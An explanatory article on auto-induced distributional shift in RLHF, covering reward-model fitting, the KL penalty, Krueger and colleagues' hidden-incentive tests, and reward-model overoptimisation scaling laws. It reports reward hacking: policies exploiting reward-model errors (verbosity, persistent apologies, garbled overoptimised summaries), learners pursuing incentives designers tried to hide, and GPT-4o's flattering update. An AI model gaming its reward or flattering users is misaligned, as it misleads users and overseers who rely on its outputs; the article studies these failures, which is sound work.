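# Auto-induced distributional shift in reinforcement learning from human feedback

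## What auto-induced distributional shift means in training from human feedback

Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in the data a learning system encounters, caused by the system's own behaviour. It matters in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models to give responses that people prefer, because the model writes much of the text used in its training. As the model changes, so does that text, and a separate model that learned to score the earlier text must now score text of a different kind. A language model that receives its own earlier writing as input may also encounter inputs unlike those in its training.

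The term "auto-induced distributional shift" comes from 2020 research on recommender systems. It fits some parts of the RLHF training procedure better than others.

### The training pipeline

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides RLHF into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising a policy. Developers repeat these steps or run them at the same time. With language models, a supervised stage usually comes first.

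Training starts from a pretrained model, which has learned from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers fine-tune it on prompts paired with good human-written responses to produce the supervised model. Like every language model, it is a *policy*, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. We write π(y | x) for the probability that the policy π answers prompt x with response y. The model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

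Developers then sample two responses to the same prompt and ask a person, the labeller, which is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. Given a prompt asking who the South African president is, Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, so the user should check recent sources. The labeller preferred GPT-4's answer. Labellers often find choosing between two answers much easier than writing an ideal one, which is a large part of why developers collect comparisons.

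A *reward model* turns the comparisons into scores. Developers usually build it from a pretrained language model by replacing the output layer with one that returns a single number, r(x, y). The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the scores to the choices:

P(labeller prefers a to b | x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance, and a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the choices the labellers actually made are as probable as possible. In practice this means minimising the average, over all labelled pairs, of

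−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where y_w is the response the labeller chose and y_l the one the labeller rejected. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. The average also runs only over pairs that somebody labelled. In the plainest version of RLHF, which Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take as their starting point, every one of those pairs comes from the supervised model. How the reward model scores other kinds of response is a matter of generalisation.

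The last stage is reinforcement learning. A copy of the supervised model writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (often one called proximal policy optimisation) makes high-scoring responses more probable. The objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · E[KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x))]

E is an average over prompts and, in the reward term, over the responses that the current policy writes. The *reference policy*, π_ref, is usually the supervised model. The subtracted term, the *KL penalty*, grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy, and the positive number β sets the penalty's weight. Liu and colleagues warn that without such a term, the policy may drift far from the supervised model and exploit weaknesses of the reward model.

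### Distributions, covariate shift and KL divergence

A distribution assigns a probability to each possible outcome, such as each prompt a user might type or each response a model might write. Machine learning usually assumes that a system will be used on data from the same distribution it was trained on, and *distributional shift* is the failure of that assumption. In *covariate shift* the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same, while in *concept shift* the right answer itself changes. For a reward model, covariate shift occurs when the policy starts to write new kinds of response while labellers' tastes stay fixed, and concept shift occurs when those tastes change.

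KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far one distribution has moved from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

with the sum running over all possible responses y. Suppose a prompt allows just two responses, A and B. The reference policy gives each of them 50%. After training, the policy gives A 90% and B 10%. The divergence is

0.9 · log(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368

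KL divergence is measured here in *nats* because the formula uses natural logarithms, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. With β at 0.1, a divergence of this size would reduce the policy's reward by about 0.037 points. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.511, so KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense. RLHF generally uses the order shown here, which weights each response by its probability under the policy.

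Real prompts allow too many responses to sum over, so training code samples responses from the policy and averages the logarithm of the ratio. The expected value of this average is the KL divergence, as Tang, Chen and He (2026) explain in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*.

### Where the term comes from

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term for an algorithm that changes "the distribution of its own inputs". Its main example is a content recommender whose developers score it on how accurately it predicts clicks. The score can improve because the recommender gets better at predicting or because its users become easier to predict. A news service that recommends inflammatory articles may attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones, which is a covariate shift in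 the user base. Exposure to a false story can also make a given reader more inclined to believe it, and presumably more interested in similar stories, which is a concept shift.

Such a shift is not always harmful. A collision-warning system changes its own data when it works, because drivers brake and avoid the crashes. Krueger and colleagues give a harmful example from medicine. In one set of records, asthmatic patients had a lower predicted risk from pneumonia because doctors had been treating them more aggressively. If a hospital used that prediction to treat them less aggressively, it would harm them and make the prediction false.

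The paper is mainly concerned with the *incentive* to cause shift, rather than with shift in general. It calls an incentive *present* when causing the shift would improve the learner's performance. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner that would come to act on it more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* from a learner that would not. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it does act on it more often than chance. For example, when some users are harder to predict than others, a recommender has an incentive to drive them away. If its training algorithm looks only at the current click, the incentive stays hidden. A learner may not pursue even a revealed incentive, for instance because it is too hard to learn which recommendations make people leave.

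Shift can also happen when the system has no incentive to cause it. *Counterfactual control incentives*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a recommender whose designers have removed any incentive to steer opinion. If every post it can recommend changes readers' minds, their minds will change whichever posts it chooses.

The same distinction applies to RLHF. The usual set-up, which Ackermann and colleagues follow, treats one prompt and one response as a complete episode. The policy gets no reward for a response's effect on later training data, so it has no direct incentive to make the reward model less accurate or its own future inputs easier. It does have an incentive to write high-scoring responses, and training it towards them, whatever they are, is enough to produce a shift.

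### The unit tests and context swapping

Krueger and colleagues built two tests of whether a developer can count on a short-sighted training algorithm to keep the incentive for distributional shift hidden. The tests are simple enough that we should expect a learner to pursue the incentive if it is revealed.

In the supervised test, the learner predicts two numbers, y₁ and y₂, in each round. Both have mean zero, so predicting zero for both gives the lowest expected squared error in that round. But if the prediction for y₂ exceeds 0.5, y₁ will have no variance in the next round and can be predicted perfectly. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on y₂ now and removes the variance of y₁ from the next round's error. If that variance is larger than 0.25, this lowers the total expected error over time. The learner passes the test if it does not raise its prediction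 for y₂ to get this reduction.

The reinforcement learning test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting although both would do better if both cooperated. Here the agent plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last round | 0 | ½ |
| Defected last round | −1 | −½ |

Defecting always adds half a point now and takes away a full point in the next round. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −½. The designers set the agent to maximise only its immediate reward, so they intend it to defect. If it cooperates, it has learned to give up immediate reward for a better future state, which the designers meant to rule out.

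Learners passed both tests almost every time under ordinary training, but they often failed when population-based training was added, even though the loss and the reward stayed the same. Population-based training runs many learners in parallel. After each interval of training steps, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best-performing 20% and then randomly perturbs settings such as the learning rate. Failures were most common with large populations and short intervals.

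One explanation for the failures is that selection between learners works over a longer period than the learning inside each of them. This explanation is incomplete, because failures also occurred when selection took place after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also picks up a correlation: an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago, so it tends to be in the better state when its reward is counted. They tried to isolate each mechanism. An outer loop that ran a standard policy-gradient algorithm on the summed reward of an interval produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, can pick up the correlation without any outer loop. It settled into mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs when the researchers gave the agent a fixed starting state and one artificial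 memory, but it always learned to defect without them.

The researchers also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but also made the user base and the users' interests change faster. They measured the change in the user base as the KL divergence between the initial and current distributions of users. The additional shift appeared only in learners that were more than 60% accurate. At low accuracy, there was less shift under population-based training than under ordinary training. The simulation is built so that recommendations change users, so it can show that a training method increases the effect, but it provides little evidence of how large the effect is on a real platform.

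Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called *context swapping*, in which several learners train in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and move to a different copy at every step. A learner that makes a sacrifice to improve its environment then leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next. In both unit tests this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, although with ten learners and selection at every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It also stopped Q-learning from ever settling into mostly cooperating. It failed in the news simulation, where it had no significant effect on the shift under population-based training and otherwise mainly hampered learning. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the copies diverge, so the best recommendation in one is no longer the best in another.

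All these learners were tiny: the agent in the prisoner's dilemma had a single adjustable parameter, and the recommender was a network with one hidden layer. The experiments show that an outer loop of selection *can* reveal an incentive that the inner algorithm hides, but not how often this happens in large models. The result is still a reason for care in RLHF, because developers who train several policies and continue from the best-scoring ones are running a selection loop of their own. *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI ADS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes giving the unit tests to language models. A commenter there raised the concern that a language model that cooperates may only be imitating a character who would, a difficulty that the small learners do not have.

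### Output shift and input shift

The term covers two different things in RLHF, and the rest of this account keeps them apart.

*Output shift* occurs when the policy's responses move outside the range of responses the reward model was trained on. Suppose that, for the question about the South African president, labellers often prefer an answer with a brief caveat to one without. The reward model may learn that caveats raise the score. Reinforcement learning could then lead the policy to answer the same question with five caveats, although no labeller ever compared such an answer with another.

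Ackermann and colleagues analyse this as covariate shift acting on the reward model. Even with unlimited labels, the reward model that best fits human preferences on the supervised model's responses generally differs from the one that best fits them on the current policy's responses. Training produces the first, which is guaranteed to be the best available only at the first update, before the policy has changed. Collecting more comparisons from the supervised model, however many, therefore does not remove the problem. The argument depends on the reward model being *misspecified*, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces human preferences exactly. A reward model that could reproduce them exactly would avoid this particular problem given unlimited data, but nobody expects to have one.

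*Input shift* occurs when the policy receives its own earlier outputs as input and these differ from the inputs it was trained on. The standard example is a model that summarises a book by summarising its sections and then summarising those summaries. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) brought the term "auto-induced distributional shift" into this field when they studied this setting in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. Outputs can also indirectly affect later inputs. Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, point to models that write to web pages or run system commands, and so alter the world their later inputs come from.

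Input shift clearly fits the 2020 definition, because the same system produces the text and later reads it. Output shift fits less well, and there is a fair objection to using the term for it. The policy's inputs are prompts, which have not changed. Its outputs have changed, and the reward model judges them less reliably, but on this view changing the outputs is simply what reinforcement learning is for. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) gives the objection some support. It reserves "distributional shift" for cases in which part of the process that generates the data changes, such as the environment's dynamics or the mechanism that produces rewards, and it does not automatically count ordinary policy updates as such a change.

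The policy and the reward model are parts of one training system. The reward model scores the policy's outputs, and those scores determine how the policy changes next, so the system as a whole changes the data it works on. Casper and colleagues use "auto-induced distributional shift" in this sense for training in which developers gather new feedback on the policy's own responses. They argue that features the reward model overrates become more common in the feedback data while features it underrates disappear, and that these errors become hard to correct once the policy no longer produces alternatives for a labeller to choose.

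That reply is most convincing when developers keep retraining the reward model, which is the case Casper and colleagues had in mind. When a reward model is trained once on a fixed dataset, they just call the problem misgeneralisation. However, Krueger and colleagues also define auto-induced distributional shift more broadly in the body of their paper, as any distributional shift that an algorithm's behaviour causes. Output shift meets that definition even with a fixed reward model, so the broader use is defensible as long as it is clear which model is receiving unfamiliar data.

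### Shift with outside causes

Much distributional shift happens regardless of what the learner does. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. Krueger and colleagues mention a crash predictor trained on summer data and applied to snowy roads. They distinguish such shift from the auto-induced kind by whether the change would have happened without the learner. A chatbot's inputs shift independently of its behaviour when a company opens it to users in a new country, or when people start asking about an event that happened after labelling ended.

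Tang and colleagues separate the two causes mathematically. They show that the reward model's average error on the current policy's responses is at most its root-mean-square error on its own training data, multiplied by a coverage coefficient. This coefficient is at most the product of two factors, one for the change in prompts and one for the change in the policy. Each factor equals 1 when nothing has changed and rises steeply when a rare prompt or response becomes common. In the earlier example, where a response went from 50% to 90%, the policy factor is about 1.28. For a response that goes from 1% to 50%, it is about 5. A reward model with a typical error of 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, could then be wrong by as much as 0.5 on average. The actual error may be smaller, since the reward model may happen to judge the rare response well.

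If a topic that made up 1% of the labelled prompts grew to half of users' prompts, the prompt factor would also be about 5. The upper bound on the error would be the same, but the KL penalty can address only a change in the policy. It compares the policy's responses with the reference policy's responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't measure changes in the prompts.

The two causes can also mix. If a chatbot becomes so cautious that some users leave, its own behaviour will change the prompts it receives, as the recommender's behaviour changed its readers. Someone looking only at the prompts could not tell this from an ordinary change in who uses the product.

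## How optimising a reward model moves outputs beyond what labellers compared

Reinforcement learning shifts a policy's outputs towards responses that the reward model scores highly. Some responses score highly only because of errors in the reward model. If the reference policy rarely produces such responses, these errors have little effect until training makes the responses common.

### How training magnifies a scoring error

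The training objective, reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy, has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best possible policy is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To find the optimal probability of a response, take its probability under the reference policy, multiply by the exponential of its score divided by β, and rescale.

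We can check this by rearranging the objective. For any policy π, the expected reward minus the penalty equals

β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* maximises the objective. Real training only approximates this optimum because developers stop after a limited number of steps, but the formula still shows in which direction and how strongly training pushes the policy.

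Suppose the reference policy gives an answer with five caveats once in every 1,000 responses. These answers are no better than the others, but the reward model scores them 2 points higher, and it gives all the other answers the same score. The share of five-caveat answers under the optimal policy then depends on β:

| β | Multiplier, exp(2/β) | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.7% |
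| 0.5 | 55 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 786 | 44% |
| 0.2 | 22,026 | 96% |

For β = 0.5, the calculation is 0.001 × 54.6 / (0.001 × 54.6 + 0.999), or about 5%. Because the score and β enter the formula only as a ratio, doubling the reward model's error has the same effect as halving β.

At β = 0.2, the average proxy reward has risen by 1.9 points and the gold reward has not changed. If people liked five-caveat answers one point less than ordinary ones, while the reward model still scored them two points higher, the gold reward would have fallen by almost one point.

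The same error can occur even if the developer doesn't change the policy's parameters. In *best-of-n sampling*, the policy writes n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest. In this example, a response with five caveats would get the highest score, so the developer would keep it. The chance that at least one response has five caveats is 10% with 100 samples and 63% with 1,000.

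### Why accuracy on the old comparisons misses the error

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out comparisons, which are labelled pairs they did not use to train it. These pairs normally come from the same source as the training pairs, so they contain the same kinds of response in the same proportions.

In the example, only 0.2% of random pairs from the reference policy include a five-caveat answer. Suppose labellers always prefer the ordinary answer and the reward model gets all these pairs wrong. Its accuracy then falls by 0.2 percentage points, perhaps from 75% to 74.8%. Nobody would notice this drop even with 10,000 held-out pairs, because the standard error from sampling the test pairs is about 0.4 points.

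After optimisation at β = 0.2, about 92% of random pairs from the policy consist of two five-caveat answers, compared with about one pair in a million under the reference policy. The held-out test therefore provides almost no evidence about how well the reward model ranks the responses it now scores.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, defines the *reward-model generalisation gap* as the difference between how well the reward model predicts preferences on the distribution that produced its comparisons and how well it predicts them on the optimised policy's distribution. Liu and colleagues liken the problem to adaptive data analysis, in which earlier results influence what an analyst looks at next. The comparison is useful because training steers the policy towards high-scoring responses rather than a random sample of unfamiliar text, so it favours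 responses whose quality the reward model overestimates.

### Measuring the rise and fall of gold reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how gold reward changes as a policy moves away from its starting point, and much later work builds on their measurements. Human judgements would have required a very large number of labels, so the OpenAI researchers replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores are the gold reward. The response this gold model preferred was, by definition, the better one.

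The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers set aside 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. They set the KL penalty to zero except in the runs that compared different penalties. The gold model scored the results.

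On average, gold reward rose at first and then fell, while proxy reward kept rising. The paper also shows what best-of-n sampling chose for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a proxy of 12 million parameters:

| Samples (n) | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
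| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Once the proxy has enough alternatives to score, it no longer gives the right answer the highest score. This single question doesn't follow the average trend, however, because its gold score recovers. The last row also shows a weakness of the method, since the gold model scores the pothole above "a sponge", the usual answer to the riddle. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any difference between the gold labels and what people want.

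### Where the fitted curves peak

The researchers summarised their results with two curves, one for each method. Both use d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. They also shifted the scores so that the initial policy's average gold reward is zero. The curves are:

- best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d · (α_bon − β_bon · d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α_RL − β_RL · log d)

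R is the gold reward, and the α and β terms are fitted constants. β_bon and β_RL are unrelated to the penalty weight β. A larger α means more gold reward for a given distance, and a larger β_bon or β_RL means the benefit declines faster with distance.

For best-of-n sampling, the slope of the curve is α_bon − 2β_bon · d. It reaches zero at

d = α_bon / (2β_bon)

where the gold reward is α_bon² / (4β_bon). (A caption in the paper gives α_bon / (2β_bon) as the maximum score, but that expression is the position of the peak.) All of the gain has gone by d = α_bon / β_bon, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence of the peak.

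For reinforcement learning, the slope is α_RL − β_RL · log d − β_RL. Setting this to zero gives log d = α_RL / β_RL − 1, so the peak is at

d = exp(α_RL / β_RL − 1)

and its height is β_RL times that distance. The gain disappears at e times the distance of the peak, or about 7.4 times its KL divergence.

The position of this second peak is very sensitive to β_RL. In a made-up example where α_RL is 1, gold reward peaks at a KL divergence of about 7 nats when β_RL is 0.5, and at about 20 nats when β_RL is 0.4. Gao and colleagues could hold α_RL constant across proxies of different sizes, while β_RL fell smoothly as the proxies grew. On the fitted curve, a modest improvement in the reward model therefore allows much more optimisation before gold reward starts to fall.

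The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, where the KL divergence, which is log n − (n − 1)/n for this method, is about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the curve predicted the new results well. The reinforcement learning curve cannot be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Alternatives with a finite slope either extrapolated worse or needed an additional constant. Both curves were chosen by trial and error to fit the data, and the paper doesn't derive them from a theory of how reward models fail.

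The amount of data mattered as well as the size of the proxy. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not improve it. Weak evidence also suggested that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimisation. Held-out tests may therefore help a developer choose between reward models, even though they do not show which unusual responses a model will overrate.

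Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy did not overoptimise sooner. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same for both. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation. This comparison involved only two sizes, so it is weak evidence about policies many times larger.

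KL divergence is also a poor way to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence to get the same improvement. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting either reward, while a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal. We can therefore tell little about the risk of overoptimisation from a figure such as "10 nats" unless we also know how the policy reached it.

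*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes overoptimisation as remarkably consistent across model sizes and training methods. These methods include direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The survey reports that overoptimisation can appear before training has completed one pass through the data.

### Why noise alone does not make gold reward fall

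Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. To interpret their curves, Gao and colleagues use David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's taxonomy, which divides the ways this can happen into four types.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the effect of noise. Suppose that the proxy score is the gold reward plus random noise that is independent of it. A response with a very high proxy score is then probably both good and lucky. If X is the gold reward, Z the noise and c the proxy score, the expected gold reward is

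E[X | X + Z = c] = E[X] + (c − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Exam marks work the same way. If skill and luck contribute equally to the variation in marks, candidates who score 20 points above average are, on average, only 10 points better than the average candidate. An employer who raises the pass mark still gets better employees, but their skill rises by less than their marks.

The fraction Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)) is positive, so expected gold reward rises whenever the proxy score rises, although noise of this kind can make the gain disappointing. This result requires the gold reward to be normally distributed. The noise must also be normal or stay within a narrow range, in which case the formula is an approximation. Rare but very large errors can break the rule, because the highest-scoring responses may then be mostly mediocre ones with a large error in their favour.

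Gold reward did fall in the experiments, so either the noise broke these assumptions or something else was happening. Gao and colleagues think the main cause was *extremal* Goodhart, in which the relationship between proxy and gold reward changes outside the range of the training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the labelled data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. Output shift then occurs as the policy writes answers longer than any in the data, where further length adds nothing or does harm. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the β terms in their curves to extremal Goodhart, and they interpret the improvement with larger proxies as greater robustness to unfamiliar responses.

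In *causal* Goodhart, the proxy relies on a feature that correlates with quality but does not cause it. For example, informative answers may tend to be long, but making an answer longer does not make it informative. Gao and colleagues expect the effect in their data to look much like that of noise, with proxy reward rising faster than gold reward. Length can lead to both causal and extremal Goodhart, but only the extremal form requires the policy to produce outputs outside the range that labellers compared.

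*Adversarial* Goodhart occurs when the policy actively manipulates the proxy. The researchers thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that the curves might not hold for more capable ones. The causes they assign to the fitted constants are an interpretation, because none of their experiments isolates one type of Goodhart from the others.

### How much more comparisons help

Gao and colleagues found that more data led to better gold scores, but they could not find a clean rule for how their constants depended on it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Their main result is that the attainable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

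√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the furthest the policy may move from its reference policy.

Their mathematical model treats writing a response as choosing an item from a large collection. The gold rewards of the items are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each item is a possible answer to a given prompt with probability p, so p represents how much the answers to different prompts overlap. Somebody compares M pairs of items, chosen without knowing the rewards or the prompt. The reference policy knows nothing about the rewards either, while the optimised policy can use the comparisons. Under these assumptions, the expected gain is at most

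σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

If a reference policy is chosen without knowledge of the rewards, a policy that stays within K nats of it can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K). This limit holds even if the second policy is chosen with exact knowledge of every reward.

The other limit comes from the labels. M comparisons involve at most 2M items, of which on average at most 2pM are possible answers to a given prompt. The labels give no information about items that were never compared, so choosing one of those brings no expected gain. Even the best compared item improves only slowly as the number of compared items grows, because the best of m draws from a normal distribution is only about σ√(2 log m) above the mean.

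With full overlap between prompts (p = 1), we can work out what additional labels are worth when K is large enough not to be the limit. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons multiplies the data-limited gain by

√(log 100,000 / log 10,000) = √(5/4) ≈ 1.12

This is an improvement of about 12% for ten times as many labels, or 11% using the exact expression in the bound. Aouad and colleagues also recommend that K grow with log(pM). Ignoring constants, ten times as much data would then justify raising K by at most about 2.3 nats. The percentage gain is larger with less overlap, because each prompt starts with fewer relevant comparisons. At p = 0.01, the same tenfold increase raises √log(pM) by about 22%.

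The bound limits the gain but does not by itself predict that gold reward will fall. To show that a policy can achieve a gain of the same order, the proof uses a proxy that gives an average score to every item nobody compared. Optimising such a proxy wouldn't move the policy towards unfamiliar responses. A neural network doesn't automatically give unfamiliar responses an average score. Its scores for them depend on the features it has learned, which is why a real policy can go past the plateau and get worse.

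Aouad and colleagues used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold model and trained proxies from Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The chat model Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 300 pairs per prompt and 300,000 in total. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these pairs, adding prompts to increase the amount of data. They then tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. They selected responses either by best-of-n sampling or by applying the exponential formula above to the sampled responses, and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy could reach.

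A curve of the form a + b√(log M) fitted these peaks closely, with R² (the share of the variation a curve accounts for) between 0.97 and 0.99. R² fell to about 0.95 to 0.96 when the researchers added realistic noise that changed about a third of the labels. Curves that grow in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. However, log M fitted almost as well as its square root, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The evidence that returns diminish sharply is therefore stronger than the evidence for this particular formula. The fitted curves also include a constant a, so the 12% figure comes from the theory, not from measurement.

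The experiment used no human labels, and its gold scores were not quite normally distributed. More importantly for output shift, it did not train a policy. Both selection methods choose only from responses the reference policy wrote, so neither can select a response too rare to appear among 8,192 samples. Reinforcement learning changes the policy a little at each step and can eventually make such responses common. The results are good evidence about how labels limit selection among ordinary responses, but weaker evidence about what happens when a policy drifts far from where it started.

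### What drifted outputs look like

Longer responses are probably the most familiar sign of drift, but they are not always a sign of failure. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. The models' summaries were longer than the human-written ones in the dataset. After adjusting for length, people preferred the largest model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time, about five percentage points less than before the adjustment. The models had learned both to write more and to include more of the important information.

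*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct against a fixed reward model with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm increased its average response length on a chat benchmark by 43%. Its win rate rose from 15.8% to 26.0%, but only from 15.5% to 21.9% after a correction for length, so some of the apparent improvement came from longer responses. Responses from LLaMA3-8B-Instruct grew by only about 15%, so the size of the effect depends on the model.

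These length figures don't show that the responses were outside the range labellers compared. Gao and colleagues describe a clearer failure from their other experiments, in which optimised policies wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

Extreme optimisation against a reward model produces obviously bad text. Stiennon and colleagues published eight summaries from a policy they had deliberately overoptimised against one of their reward models. The summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics said that a "28yo dude" "stubbornly postponees" starting the hobby, and that this was damaging his fitness. All eight summaries contain "negatively effecting", three question marks in a row and "pls", and seven include a request for help. Six contain "stubbornly", although the posts concern subjects as different as a broken fridge and a password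 left saved on a work computer.

The summaries still give a rough idea of each post, so the policy was still using the posts' content, but it had settled on a single style that its reward model overrated. The cause is unusually clear because the researchers deliberately optimised too far to produce these samples. Further tests would be needed to establish which of the repeated features raised the reward model's scores.

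Huang and colleagues report a failure that closely fits the worked example, with apologies in place of caveats. They say the reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses that contained an apology, and that optimising for these scores made the policy apologise persistently until training collapsed. However, the paper describes a single case and explains the cause in a figure caption. It does not report a test such as adding apologies to otherwise identical responses and measuring the change in score, so the explanation remains an inference.

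OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a better-known case from a public product, but its connection to output shift is less certain. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. That May, the company said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping such behaviour in check. OpenAI's standard evaluations and user trials had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off.

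That is OpenAI's diagnosis, but the company did not publish an experiment separating the effects of the individual changes. OpenAI also describes a change in the reward itself. Users may have given a thumbs-up to the same kind of flattering answers the model later produced, in which case the policy could have become more flattering without leaving the range of responses that people had rated.

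## What the KL penalty limits and what it lets through

Developers usually counter this drift with the KL penalty, which limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy on average. The penalty does not directly limit the reward model's errors on the responses the policy writes.

### How training computes the penalty

For each sampled response, the training code looks up the probability that the current policy and the reference policy give to every token. Summing the logarithms of these probabilities gives log π(y | x) and log π_ref(y | x). The code then trains on the adjusted reward

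r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

If a response has become 1,000 times as likely as it was under the reference policy, the natural log of that ratio is 6.9, so with β at 0.1 the response loses 0.69 points. A response that has become less likely gains points. The average of these adjustments is the KL penalty.

In the five-caveat example, with β at 0.2, the reward model scores the five-caveat answers 2 points higher than ordinary ones. The KL penalty deducts more from them as they become more common. When they reach 96% of responses, the deduction is 1.37 points, which reduces their lead to 0.63 points. The penalty term also adds 0.63 points to the ordinary answers, because they are now much rarer than before. The two kinds then score equally, so no further change raises the objective, and the divergence is 6.4 nats.

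Developers have no rule for choosing β. Wu and colleagues set it ad hoc to reach a range of KL divergence they considered reasonable. They used 0.02 for most runs and also tried 0.01 and 0.03. Other developers adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) note in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. In both cases, someone has to decide how much divergence is acceptable.

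A fixed β does imply a limit of sorts. The reference policy has a penalty of zero, so any policy that does at least as well on the penalised objective must satisfy

KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ (gain in average proxy reward) / β

With β at 0.02, a one-point gain in proxy reward offsets the penalty on up to 50 nats of KL divergence from the reference policy. The penalty therefore sets no fixed limit on divergence, because a large enough gain in proxy reward can offset it. A gain that comes from the reward model's mistakes offsets the penalty as much as a real improvement with the same proxy reward.

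These formulas don't include the gold reward, so shifting toward a rare response incurs the same penalty whether or not the reward model judges that response correctly. The policy can exploit an error about a common kind of response with only a small increase in KL divergence. For example, if the reward model overrates long answers and the reference policy already writes them 40% of the time, the policy can double that share with a KL divergence of about a third of a nat.

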